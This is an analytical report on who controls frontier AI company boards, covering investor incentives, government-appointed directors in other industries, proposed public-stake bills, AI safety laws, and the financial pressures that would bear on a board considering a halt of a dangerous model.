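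The large funds did not rebel again. Early in 2024 Exxon sued two investors who had filed a climate proposal. The Californian pension fund CalPERS voted against the whole board in protest, but every director won at least 87% of the vote that May. By then oil prices had recovered and Exxon's shares had done very well.

### Why the incentive may be too weak

Index fund managers vote the shares their funds hold, but they keep very little of any increase in value that results. If a manager who charges 0.04% a year raises a fund's value by $1 billion, the manager earns another $400,000 a year, and rival funds that did nothing get the same rise in value. Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three largest managers spent less than 0.2% of their fee income on overseeing companies.

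Funds that do act may get into legal trouble. Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce output. In August 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. Persuading several competitors to produce less of something harmful is close to what Condon recommends. A fund manager who asked several AI companies to slow down could face similar accusations. Since February 2025, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission have also treated a fund as trying to influence control if it makes its votes for directors depend on a specific demand. A fund with more than 5% of a company must then disclose much more.

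Many other investors don't hold shares for long enough to care about long-term damage. A hedge fund that plans to sell within a year can profit from a release whose damage appears after three years. This objection hardly applies to index funds, which may own the same company for decades.

Limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose only what they invested, is a bigger problem. If a $1 trillion company does $10 trillion of damage, its owners lose at most $1 trillion through that company. Condon and Gordon can reply that a diversified owner would also lose on other shares, but much of the damage would fall on households, governments and private businesses. If only $4 trillion of the $10 trillion in the earlier example fell on listed companies, the expected loss to the market would be $40 billion. That is less than the $50 billion gain, so the index fund would want the release.

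Some losses don't affect the value of a portfolio. A death lowers it only through lost sales or lost work. Human extinction would make all shares worthless, but so would a total market collapse that everyone survived. The argument for diversified owners is therefore most convincing for disasters that are large but mainly financial, such as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the banks.

Diversified investors are also heavily invested in AI. In late 2025 Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up about a quarter of the S&P 500's value. *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026), a report on how investors are responding to AI risks, describes the world's largest investors as "betting big" on AI. If one company halts a model, its rivals may take its customers, and an index fund that also owns the rivals would then lose little. A slowdown across the industry would cost the fund a lot of money,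 even if it were the only way to make people safer.

### What investors' associations asked for

Large investors organized against founder control in 2026, when SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, prepared to go public. In May, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost wrote *Letter to SpaceX re IPO* (2026) on behalf of New York and Californian public pension funds with more than $1 trillion. The funds track market indexes, so SpaceX would become an "unavoidable holding" for them. They objected that only shareholders Elon Musk controlled could remove him, and asked SpaceX either to give every share one vote or to end some shares' extra votes within seven years.

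In June the Council of Institutional Investors' letter *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026) made similar demands. The Council pointed out that the ten-vote shares would also elect 51% of the directors as a separate class for as long as even one such share existed. Musk could therefore sell most of his stock and still choose the majority of the board. Chief Investment Officer's *Council of Institutional Investors Warns of SpaceX Governance Risk* reports that sixteen of the Council's members signed the letter and that a Danish pension fund excluded SpaceX from its investments. SpaceX still raised more than $85 billion in its listing, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (2026).

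Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes shareholders of technology companies, extended the campaign to OpenAI and Anthropic in *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026). It argued that AI matters too much for a few "founder kings" to control it, and that investors have the most leverage before a company goes public. Anthropic still gave its founders a majority of the general vote when it went public that November.

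Some evidence on returns supports these investors. MSCI's *The Performance Record of Control Skew in US IPOs* (2026) found that newly listed American companies with unequal votes had lower average returns since 2011 than those with equal votes. About 79% of companies with several share classes fell more than 70% from their peak price, compared with 50% of those with a single class. Jay Ritter's figures for technology companies since 1980 show higher returns for companies with unequal votes, so the result seems to depend on which companies and years a study includes.

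The two main proxy advisers, ISS and Glass Lewis, generally recommend that investors vote against some directors at companies with unequal voting rights, unless those rights become equal within about seven years. Since 2025 Glass Lewis has also been willing to oppose directors whose poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. That policy applies only after the harm has happened, and it doesn't cover harm to anyone else.

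The associations' main principle, applied consistently, would rule out Anthropic's Trust as well as its founders' share. The Council opposes any arrangement that separates votes from economic ownership, and the Trust elects most of the board without having an economic stake in the company. If Anthropic had one vote per share and no special classes, its ordinary shareholders would elect all seven directors, and a director who wanted to hold back a profitable model would have to convince them that doing so was good for their portfolios.

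## How governments and regulators put directors on company boards

As of December 2026, no government appears to have appointed a director at any of the American companies that build frontier AI, though former officials sit on some of their boards, such as the retired general Paul Nakasone at OpenAI. The Chinese state has directors on boards within ByteDance and Alibaba, two groups that build leading models, but apparently not on the boards that make decisions about those models.

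### State directors in China

In April 2021 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, sold 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary to three entities, one of which belonged to the country's internet regulator. The government also got a seat on the subsidiary's board, according to BusinessLIVE's *Beijing tightens grip with 1% stake and seat on board* (2021). The subsidiary held the licenses for a video app and a news service. The Irish Times (2023) reported a similar deal at Alibaba. A state fund bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed a director with the same name as a mid-level official at the regulator. The aim was tighter control over what Alibaba's streaming and browser businesses showed people.

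Chinese officials call these holdings "special management shares". In 2016 the media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1% of a company, a board seat and the right to review content. The internet regulator then ordered all online news providers to adopt the system in 2017, according to Sayari's *China’s Use of Golden Shares*. Angela Zhang, a law professor, says in Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* that the shares have also given the government vetoes over important corporate decisions.

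These seats were created to control media. The Chinese state has other ways to stop an AI model, so a director mainly gives it earlier information. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register chatbots with the regulator before offering them to the public. In 2020, regulators also halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start, without needing a vote on its board.

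China's AI start-ups have also received state money. Government-backed venture funds often get some decision-making rights when they invest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Those rights need not include a board seat.

Governments have used five main methods in other industries. The table starts with the one that gives them the most direct choice of directors.

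| Method | Example | What the government gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct appointment | Fannie Mae, until 2008 | Five of 18 seats |
| Golden share | U.S. Steel, since 2025 | One seat and several vetoes |
| Regulator-approved directors | India's stock exchanges | Approval of about half the board |
| Government-approved trustees | Foreign-owned US defense contractors | Approval of the people who hold the votes |
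| Approval and removal only | British and American banks | Power to refuse some candidates and remove some directors |

### The president's directors at Fannie Mae

Fannie Mae buys home mortgages from American lenders. Congress created it as a government agency in 1938 and turned it into a company with private shareholders in 1968. According to Inman (2007), its charter provided for 18 directors, five of whom the president appointed. These five served one-year terms and had the same duties to the company as the other 13 directors, who could outvote them.

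Presidents often gave the seats to allies. George W. Bush's choices included Victor Ashe, a friend from Yale and the mayor of Knoxville. At Freddie Mac, a similar company with the same arrangement, Bill Clinton appointed Rahm Emanuel, who had just left the White House staff. The Chicago Tribune later reported that Emanuel made at least $320,000 for about 14 months on the board and served on none of its working committees.

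Some directors appointed by the president were on Fannie Mae's board while its managers misstated profits for years. Its regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), partly blamed the board in 2006. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Fannie’s Board Could be Gone by Year’s End* quotes the finding that directors had failed "to be sufficiently informed" and to act independently of the chairman, Franklin Raines. An earlier report by a former senator, Warren Rudman, had largely cleared the directors. There is no sign that the president's appointees warned anyone about the accounts, although they could act as a group, as they did when they submitted a comment on a proposed governance rule. OFHEO's *Corporate Governance* lists that comment separately from the company's.

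The Bush administration stopped filling the president's five seats on Fannie Mae's board in 2004, and all five were empty in May 2007. The president had no directors on the board in the years when Fannie Mae bought many of the risky mortgages that later ruined it. Congress abolished the seats in July 2008, and the government took control of the company that September. It would be unfair to blame the president's directors for the collapse, but an appointer can't use its seats to prevent a collapse if it leaves them empty.

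The government then gained almost total power over the board. Fannie Mae's *Board of Directors* explains that a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, took over all the rights of the shareholders and directors, and that the present directors serve on its behalf. In March 2025 the agency's new head, a political appointee named Bill Pulte, removed most of the directors of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and made himself chair of both boards while also supervising the two companies as their regulator.

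### The golden share in U.S. Steel

The US government demanded a golden share in U.S. Steel as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel in June 2025. S&P Global (2025) reports that this single preferred share lets the government appoint one independent director. The government can also veto decisions including closing plants, moving the headquarters from Pittsburgh and relocating the company abroad, according to AIST's *Trump Appoints Two Commerce Officials to Oversee U.S. Steel Golden Share Agreement* (2025). Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) reports that the powers belong to Donald Trump personally while he is president and then pass to the Treasury and Commerce Departments.

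The administration first used the share before it had a director on the board. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the chief executive that Trump would block the plan, and the company dropped it. A veto can work within days because its holder doesn't need to win a board majority or an argument.

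Two months later, President Trump appointed David Shapiro, a lawyer at the Commerce Department, as a director of U.S. Steel (Trump, 2025, *Letter of November 20, 2025*). Shapiro is independent of the company but hardly of the president, who can end his term at any time. The term also ends if Shapiro leaves the government.

A similar golden share in an AI company could let one official stop the release of a dangerous model. But the vetoes at U.S. Steel exist to keep plants open and production in the United States. Similar vetoes could let a government block an AI company from shutting down a data center or withdrawing a model that the military uses. The list of vetoes is therefore the first thing to check when judging whether a golden share would improve safety, before the board seat.

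Owning more of a company doesn't necessarily give a government more power over it. In August 2025 the United States took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to have no director on its board and to vote with the board on most matters. It has much more control over U.S. Steel, although it owns only one share of that company.

### Public interest directors at India's exchanges

A stock exchange earns money from the traders whose conduct it is supposed to police. India's securities regulator, SEBI, tries to manage this conflict of interest by requiring "public interest directors", who must have no ties to the traders. The exchange proposes them and SEBI approves them. The board must have at least as many public interest directors as shareholder representatives, and its chair must be a public interest director. An AI company has a similar conflict when it tests a model that it wants to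 sell.

The National Stock Exchange, India's largest, had such a board and still failed badly. Between about 2010 and 2014, some brokers could receive prices slightly before others through servers at the exchange's site. A whistleblower, not a public interest director, alerted SEBI in 2015.

The second failure involved the chief executive, Chitra Ramkrishna. In 2022 SEBI found that she had emailed confidential information, including financial projections and board agendas, to an unidentified person whom she described as a yogi in the Himalayas. She had also followed this person's advice on staff, and hired an adviser, Anand Subramanian, at about ten times his previous salary. The board learned of serious problems in 2016, but it let her resign that December and kept the matter from SEBI. Public interest directors were supposed to report important issues to SEBI under its rules.

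The exchange applied to list its own shares later that month, so its directors had a strong commercial reason to avoid a scandal. SEBI's approval had kept brokers out of those seats, but it had not made the directors loyal to SEBI. They worked with the exchange's managers all year and seem to have seen protecting the exchange's reputation as part of their job.

### Trustees whom the Pentagon approves

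The United States combines a trust with a regulator at some foreign-owned defense contractors. A company needs a security clearance to do classified work, and a foreign owner could use its votes to obtain classified information. A federal regulation, 32 CFR 117.11, lets the owner keep the company if the owner gives up enough control.

The two strictest arrangements are the voting trust and the proxy agreement. In a voting trust, the owner transfers its shares to trustees. Under a proxy agreement, it keeps the shares but hands over the votes. Either way, at least three American citizens with security clearances hold the votes and sit on the company's board. They must have no earlier involvement with the company or its owner, and the government must approve them. The owner still receives the profits, and its consent can be required for a few major decisions, such as selling the business, merging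 it or filing for bankruptcy.

Leonardo DRS, the American subsidiary of the Italian defense company Leonardo, operated under a proxy agreement until about 2022. Although the Italian state is its largest shareholder, Leonardo agreed to own the subsidiary without ordinary control in return for access to the American defense market.

This arrangement is the closest existing model for a trust like Anthropic's with a public check on the trustees. Much like Anthropic's trust, it separates voting power from financial stakes. The main difference is that the government has to approve each trustee, so the trustees cannot simply fill a vacancy with a friend. Their security clearances would also be useful at an AI company, because intelligence agencies could tell all of them about a foreign plan to steal a model. A single cleared director on an ordinary board could not share the details with uncleared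 colleagues.

The Pentagon has a clear goal, though, which is to keep secrets from the foreign owner. Trustees at an AI company would have to judge whether a model was too dangerous to release, and a government could disagree with them for good or bad reasons. It might, for example, reject every candidate who seemed likely to refuse military work. A contractor that breaks its agreement can also lose its clearance and most of its business, whereas an AI company with millions of private customers could refuse the trustees and give up government contracts. This arrangement would therefore probably have to be required by law, for example as a condition of a license to train very capable systems.

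### How bank supervisors approve and remove directors

Bank supervisors usually let shareholders choose directors but can reject some of the people chosen. In Britain, a bank's chair, its chief executive and the heads of its main board committees need supervisors' approval before taking up their posts. Most other outside directors don't need approval. In the United States, a bank in financial trouble must notify its supervisor before adding a director, and the supervisor can object.

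Approval depends on how well the supervisor judges people. In 2010 Britain's regulator interviewed and approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with very little banking experience, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. The regulator knew about his inexperience and asked for deputies who understood banking. Three years later the bank was £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers told a parliamentary committee that it had about £3 billion of assets when it had £47 billion. Approval alone might likewise fail to put competent people on an AI company's safety committee.

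An influential supervisor can get people removed very quickly. In July 2012, after Barclays admitted trying to manipulate an important interest rate, the governor of the Bank of England told the bank's chair that its chief executive, Bob Diamond, had lost the regulators' support. Diamond resigned the next morning. The governor had no legal power to dismiss him, but a bank can hardly operate when its supervisors don't trust its leader.

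Formal removal in the United States is harder. A supervisor generally has to prove that the person committed misconduct, that it caused harm or benefited them, and that they were dishonest or seriously disregarded the bank's safety. A supervisor might not be able to remove a director who voted for a legal but reckless risk. In 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve stopped the bank from growing instead of formally removing directors. The bank agreed to replace four directors that year. It chose the new directors itself, and the growth limit lasted until 2025.

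This approach could suit AI. A regulator that can limit a company's training runs until its board improves has a powerful way to get directors replaced without having to find the replacements itself.

### Stone's and Omarova's proposals

The law professor Christopher Stone proposed public directors for large American companies in *Where the Law Ends* (1975). He thought that fines and lawsuits often fail because they come after the harm, and because the people who pay may not be the people who made the decision. He wanted "general public directors" who would spend about half their working time on one company, with a staff and a right to inspect its records. They would find problems early and pass information between the company and the outside world, but they would not control the board.

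Stone also proposed "special public directors" for companies that kept breaking the law or belonged to an industry with a particular hazard. These directors would have expertise in that hazard. At an AI company, one might be a biologist who oversees how the company tests whether its models can help someone make biological weapons. Stone's proposal avoids the main weakness of the president's directors at Fannie Mae, who had no staff and no particular job, but it still depends on the government choosing experts over political allies.

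Saule Omarova, a law professor at Cornell, made a stronger proposal for banks in *Bank Governance and Systemic Stability* (2017). The government would hold a golden share in each bank whose failure could damage the whole financial system. It could use the share's strongest powers only when the bank's conduct threatened financial stability, and could then intervene in the bank's management before it failed.

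An emergency power like this could suit AI because an official would leave ordinary products alone and step in only when a model crossed a defined danger threshold. But a company and a government may disagree for months about whether a model has become dangerous, whereas a bank's capital and cash give regulators at least rough numbers to judge by. If the government alone decides, the emergency power may become permanent.

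### The Sanders bill and other plans for AI companies

In June 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill that would give a public fund half the stock of each large AI company. It covers companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales, from model developers to chipmakers. A company that also has other businesses would have to split off its AI business before the fund received its stock. A seven-person commission would vote the fund's shares and put as many representatives as possible on each board.

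The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, could not own a stake in the companies, and could be dismissed only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. The courts may not uphold that protection, because the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of several agencies with similar protections.

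The bill deals well with divided loyalty. The commission's directors could put public safety and worker welfare ahead of profit, even if the company's charter or state law required otherwise, and nobody could sue them for it.

Holding half the votes would have very different effects at different companies. Suppose the fund holds 50% of the votes at a company with many small shareholders. If the other shareholders cast nine-tenths of their votes, all for rival candidates, the fund wins by 50% to 45% and elects the whole board. Some shareholders almost always fail to vote, so half the votes is usually enough at such a company.

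Anthropic would be an exception. The bill requires companies to hand over new shares of every class in proportion, and Anthropic's only Class T share belongs to the Trust. On that wording, the fund would get a second Class T share, and the trustees and the commission would each have half the votes for four of the seven directors. If they disagreed, neither could elect a new director or remove one without cause, so the sitting directors would stay. The trustees could therefore lose their quickest way to respond to a dangerous decision, even though the bill is meant to give the public more control. OpenAI's Foundation would face a similar tie over its Class N shares.

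The fund would also own half of every major American AI company, so it could in principle ask them all to slow down together. But the bill forbids the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate competitors' behavior. Lawmakers had good reason to worry about price-fixing, but the ban might also prevent a joint pause.

The public would have money at stake too. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. If a halt cut the fund's value by a third, each person's payment would fall by over $300. Even commission members who own no AI stock might hesitate to vote for a halt, because the politicians who choose them need the public's votes.

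Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, went further that month with a campaign plan, *First, Do No Harm* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), which proposed that the public appoint or elect "50%+1" of the directors at frontier AI companies. These directors could not go back to work for a major technology company, which would rule out moves like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's from Anthropic's Trust to its management. The plan leaves open who would make the appointments and how an election would work. El-Sayed won a Senate seat in November (Guillen, *El-Sayed becomes first Muslim U.S. senator*, 2026).

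The plan's precedents are weaker than they look. The Norwegian state, which owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, keeps serving officials off such boards and uses its shareholder votes instead, although the plan says Norway has seats on Equinor's board. The plan also cites the public-interest directors of the Federal Reserve's regional banks. One of them, Stephen Friedman, chaired the New York Fed in 2008 while sitting on the board of Goldman Sachs. He bought more Goldman stock after the New York Fed became Goldman's supervisor, and resigned in 2009 when this became public.

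Other plans would give the government money but little say over directors. In June 2026 Trump confirmed talks about government stakes in AI companies (Deutscher, 2026). Moon (2026) reported that Sam Altman had suggested a 5% stake in each leading company. A 5% holder can't elect a director at a company with one vote per share unless many other shareholders vote the same way.

Roll Call (2026) judged the Sanders bill unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. That control ends in January 2027, but the bill expires with the current Congress, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Trump could also veto it. The Congressional Research Service says companies or shareholders might challenge the transfer of stock as unconstitutional.

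Some critics of the AI companies don't want the government to own them either. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees with Sanders that the concentration of power is the most urgent danger but rejects the 50% stake as the answer. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026) prefers purpose trusts, because several trusts could pursue different public goals. Having several trusts would protect the public against one bad government but would do less to stop a dangerous race, since a trust that favored speed could release what more cautious trusts held back.

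### Whether government directors would make AI safer

The best argument for having governments appoint directors is that AI companies may make decisions that affect everyone, and voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's trustees. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes in companies partly for their civic benefits. But voters' influence over directors would be indirect. Under the Sanders bill, people would vote for a president who picked the commissioners who picked the directors, and few would choose a president based on who might end up on company boards.

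A government can also find out things that private trustees don't know, such as whether a foreign state is trying to steal a model or terrorists are looking for help with a weapon. Directors with this information could stop a release that looked safe to the rest of the board.

Government directors may have no interest in profits, depending on how the government gets its seats. A golden share has no economic value, but a large stake gives the government a financial reason to help the company grow. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that even 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion. Governments also want jobs, tax revenue and a lead over China, and a halt to AI development can threaten all of these even if the treasury loses nothing as a shareholder.

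The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, warns that government directors would use AI companies for unrelated political aims. It also expects companies to use those directors to lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. Both fears are reasonable. The government's seats at Fannie Mae went to political friends, and so did the seats that Hawaii's justices controlled at the Bishop Estate. An AI company could also offer a friendly director a far better job after their term.

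A government that wants a dangerous capability for itself is more worrying. In early 2026 the US Department of War declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The company could refuse because the department did not appoint its directors. If the government had appointed four directors on a board of seven, they might have been able to accept the same demand by majority vote. Private companies can misuse powerful AI too, but a government already has an army and police, and controlling the board would remove one of the few bodies that could refuse it.

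This objection is weaker against a regulator that can only reject or remove directors, since it can't install people who will obey it. It could still pressure a board by threatening to remove its members. Fixed terms and public reasons for each decision would help, as would giving the power to an agency that doesn't buy AI for the military.

### Laws that regulate conduct instead

Governments can also regulate AI companies regardless of who sits on their boards. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who warn about dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce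 serious risks, and since August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to fine them and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

None of these laws governs who sits on a board. Conditions that two attorneys general put on OpenAI do require some Foundation directors to stay off the company's board, but those conditions apply only to OpenAI.

The laws do affect what a board knows and oversees. Under SB 53, a large developer must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and must share those reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter. Such reports could have helped the directors at Fannie Mae or the National Stock Exchange more than a new way of appointing them would have. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they are following the Act. Signatories agree to make a board or similar body responsible for overseeing serious risks,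 but the code does not specify who should sit on it.

A recall order is more reliable than a board seat when the regulator knows about the danger, because the company has to obey even if every director disagrees. It also works at Meta, where outside directors can't outvote Mark Zuckerberg's shares. But a regulator usually depends on what the company reports, and may hear about a model only after staff have been using it internally for months. Penalties can also be small. SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which a company could easily earn back from a successful model.

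Directors are useful even under a strong regulator because they can demand information before anyone has broken a law and can stop an internal experiment as well as a public release. The government doesn't have to choose them, since it could instead require every frontier company to have directors with AI safety expertise, their own staff and a duty to report serious dangers to the regulator. The reporting duty at India's exchanges was hard to enforce, so an AI law would need real penalties for directors who fail to report.

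## How commercial pressure reaches a board without votes

When Anthropic listed in November 2026, seven technology companies bought $26 billion of its new Class N shares, which do not let them vote for directors. Anthropic named the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners. According to Zinner, five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

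These companies can't remove directors for holding back a model. But the directors still have to consider what Anthropic owes its suppliers, whether promised financing will arrive, and what staff and shareholders will do if the share price falls.

### Bills that continue during a halt

By November 2026, Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that cancellation rights or prerequisites apply to $213.8 billion of this. The remaining $682 billion or so equals about ten years of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

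Anthropic's contracts with the three big cloud companies set minimum payments that it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity. The table combines the terms described in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) with the November 2 minimums from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can get out |
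| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 2033 | After a serious breach, or for capacity that Microsoft never delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, according to Rijo's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (2026).

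Fixed bills make a halt more expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $9 billion, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, on computing and infrastructure. If a halt had cut both revenue and these costs in half, Anthropic would have had about $3.7 billion left after paying them. If revenue had halved but the costs had stayed the same, it would have been about $0.8 billion short.

For now, though, Anthropic could afford a long halt, and a director who says in early 2027 that it can't afford to delay a model by six months will be wrong. Mowshowitz put its cash at $131 billion before the listing, which then brought in about $117 billion more after fees. Only $70.7 billion of the commitments fall due in the year from October 2026, so the company could pay three years of bills at that rate with no revenue, leaving aside salaries and other costs. It could also use the idle capacity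 for safety research.

That will change as the company spends the money and signs new contracts. Of the possible appointers, only a government could pay such bills itself during a very long halt, but it would also face the most public anger about them. Scherer (2026), in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, argues that workers, small investors and retirees will bear the losses when Anthropic's bills come due. Roosevelt Institute's *Policy Experts Discuss Anthropic and the Generative-AI Economy's Financing Web* (2026) adds that a downturn would also hurt people who own no AI stocks.

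Trustees and founders have more power over future contracts than over existing ones. The directors they elect could insist that new contracts let the company postpone payments during a safety halt. Suppliers would charge for that right, but buying it in advance would be cheaper than negotiating for it in a crisis. Anthropic's right to cancel the SpaceXAI deal is less useful than it looks, because SpaceXAI can cancel on the same terms and its owner, Elon Musk's SpaceX, competes with Anthropic.

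### Financing with conditions

Some of Anthropic's suppliers have also promised it money if it meets certain conditions. Under an agreement from March 2026, Google paid about $10 billion immediately and offered up to $20 billion more. Google's share purchase at the listing then reduced the $20 billion to $10 billion. Rijo reports from the exhibits to the prospectus that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, but that figure is too high.

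| Company | Financing line after the listing | Main condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets, and conditions in certain computing agreements with third parties |
| Amazon | Up to $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion | Milestones for computing capacity |
| AMD | Up to $2.5 billion | Delivery and deployment of its chips |
| Broadcom | Up to $42 billion | Anthropic can use it only for rent on Broadcom's equipment |

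Google's targets are for Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months, and if Anthropic misses them, Google can defer the money linked to them. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but it blacked them out in the public copy, so outsiders can't tell how far revenue would have to fall before Google could defer the money. Broadcom's notes normally carry 9% interest, but 13% if Anthropic draws them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On the full $42 billion, the difference would be about $1.7 billion a year.

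These conditions all favor growth, and none mentions safety. A company that halts its best model may miss a revenue target and have no use for more chips, so it could lose access to money when it needs it. However, the amounts are small compared with the cash Anthropic already has, and Zinner points out that the existence of these rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

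The cloud companies also control much of Anthropic's access to customers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that their marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Google earns money when Anthropic grows, but it would gain customers for its Gemini models if Anthropic paused.

A board can best resist this kind of pressure when trustees appoint its directors. Trustees own nothing that rises in value when Anthropic meets a target, and the directors they appoint don't need Google's support to keep their seats. A parent company is the worst choice to appoint directors because it also provides the money.

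### Employees who own stock

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). That averages about $44 million each, although early employees presumably have far more than recent ones. If a halt cut the share price by a third, the average employee would lose almost $15 million on paper.

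OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 how much power employees have when they threaten to leave together. Anthropic's listing has made leaving easier, because its employees can now sell shares on the stock market instead of waiting for the company to arrange a sale. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. But Rijo found that employees who join a competitor lose their Class E voting stock, so they also lose their say over the Trust's designated director.

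Money also makes it easier to resign over safety. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought it was developing AI recklessly, and he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters on the day of the listing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. If so, fewer employees may now be willing to lose money over a halt.

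Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, told NPR that in a dispute over delaying a model, founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Employees could do this formally through their vote on one board seat, or informally by threatening to leave.

NPR describes another way to get around the trustees, which is to dissolve the Trust. It reports that this takes the approval of all seven founders, so any one of them could block it, and of a majority of the voting shareholders. A Chinese account of a TechCrunch story gave the figure as 85% instead. Perhaps NPR's rule applies while the founders have their special share and the 85% rule applies afterwards. Under NPR's rule, if the special share counts towards the majority, the seven founders could end the Trust by themselves and then elect the whole board.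 If it doesn't, they would need holders of roughly another 36% of the Class A shares.

Founders resist pressure from employees better than trustees do. Most of the staff chose to work for the founders and would be more likely to accept a costly halt from Dario Amodei than from directors they had barely met. Trustees who wanted a halt that the founders opposed would be in the weakest position, because the staff could follow the founders to another company.

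### The share price

Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, and Nolan reports that its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion by November 28. No director lost a seat as a result. At most listed companies, a low share price attracts buyers who may replace the board, but the Trust's seats and the founders' special share make that almost impossible at Anthropic.

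A low share price still makes it more expensive to raise money. To raise $50 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to issue about 3.3% more shares, but at $1 trillion it would have to issue 5% more. The same applies when it uses stock to buy another company or hire a researcher. A grant worth $1 million takes about 12,000 shares at the offering price of $83, and 20,000 shares at $50. Existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company each time it issues shares.

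Tallarita expects investors to push back when a safety decision hurts profits and the share price falls. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicts that Anthropic will spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience. Mowshowitz is more optimistic about the company's finances and calculates that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

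The stock market can also affect a company's structure before the company lists. A scholar told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure prevented a listing at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change their 2025 agreement. That change would weaken a safeguard under pressure from investors who had not cast a vote.

Founders with secure voting control can wait for the share price to recover. Meta's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value in 2022 while investors complained about Mark Zuckerberg's spending on virtual reality. He laid off 11,000 employees that November but continued the virtual reality work, which lost even more money the next year. A founder with this control can therefore ignore investors on what he cares about most, which helps safety only if safety is his top priority.

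NPR values each Anthropic founder's stake at more than $20 billion, so if the company's valuation fell by a third, each founder would lose about $7 billion, including money they have pledged to give away. Trustees would lose none of their own money, so they are the better choice to appoint directors when the valuation is falling. But they would still be responsible for a company that has to raise money at the lower valuation, and executives could truthfully tell them that another month of delay would put the mission at risk.

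### Lawsuits over the balancing duty

Section 367 of the Delaware Code limits who can sue a public benefit corporation's directors over the balancing duty. At a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. At a listed company, they must together own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million of stock, whichever is less.

Anthropic's listing therefore made these lawsuits much easier to bring. In May 2026, when investors valued the company at $965 billion, a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. At the offering price, anyone with about 24,000 shares can now sue. That includes many investment funds and probably many employees.

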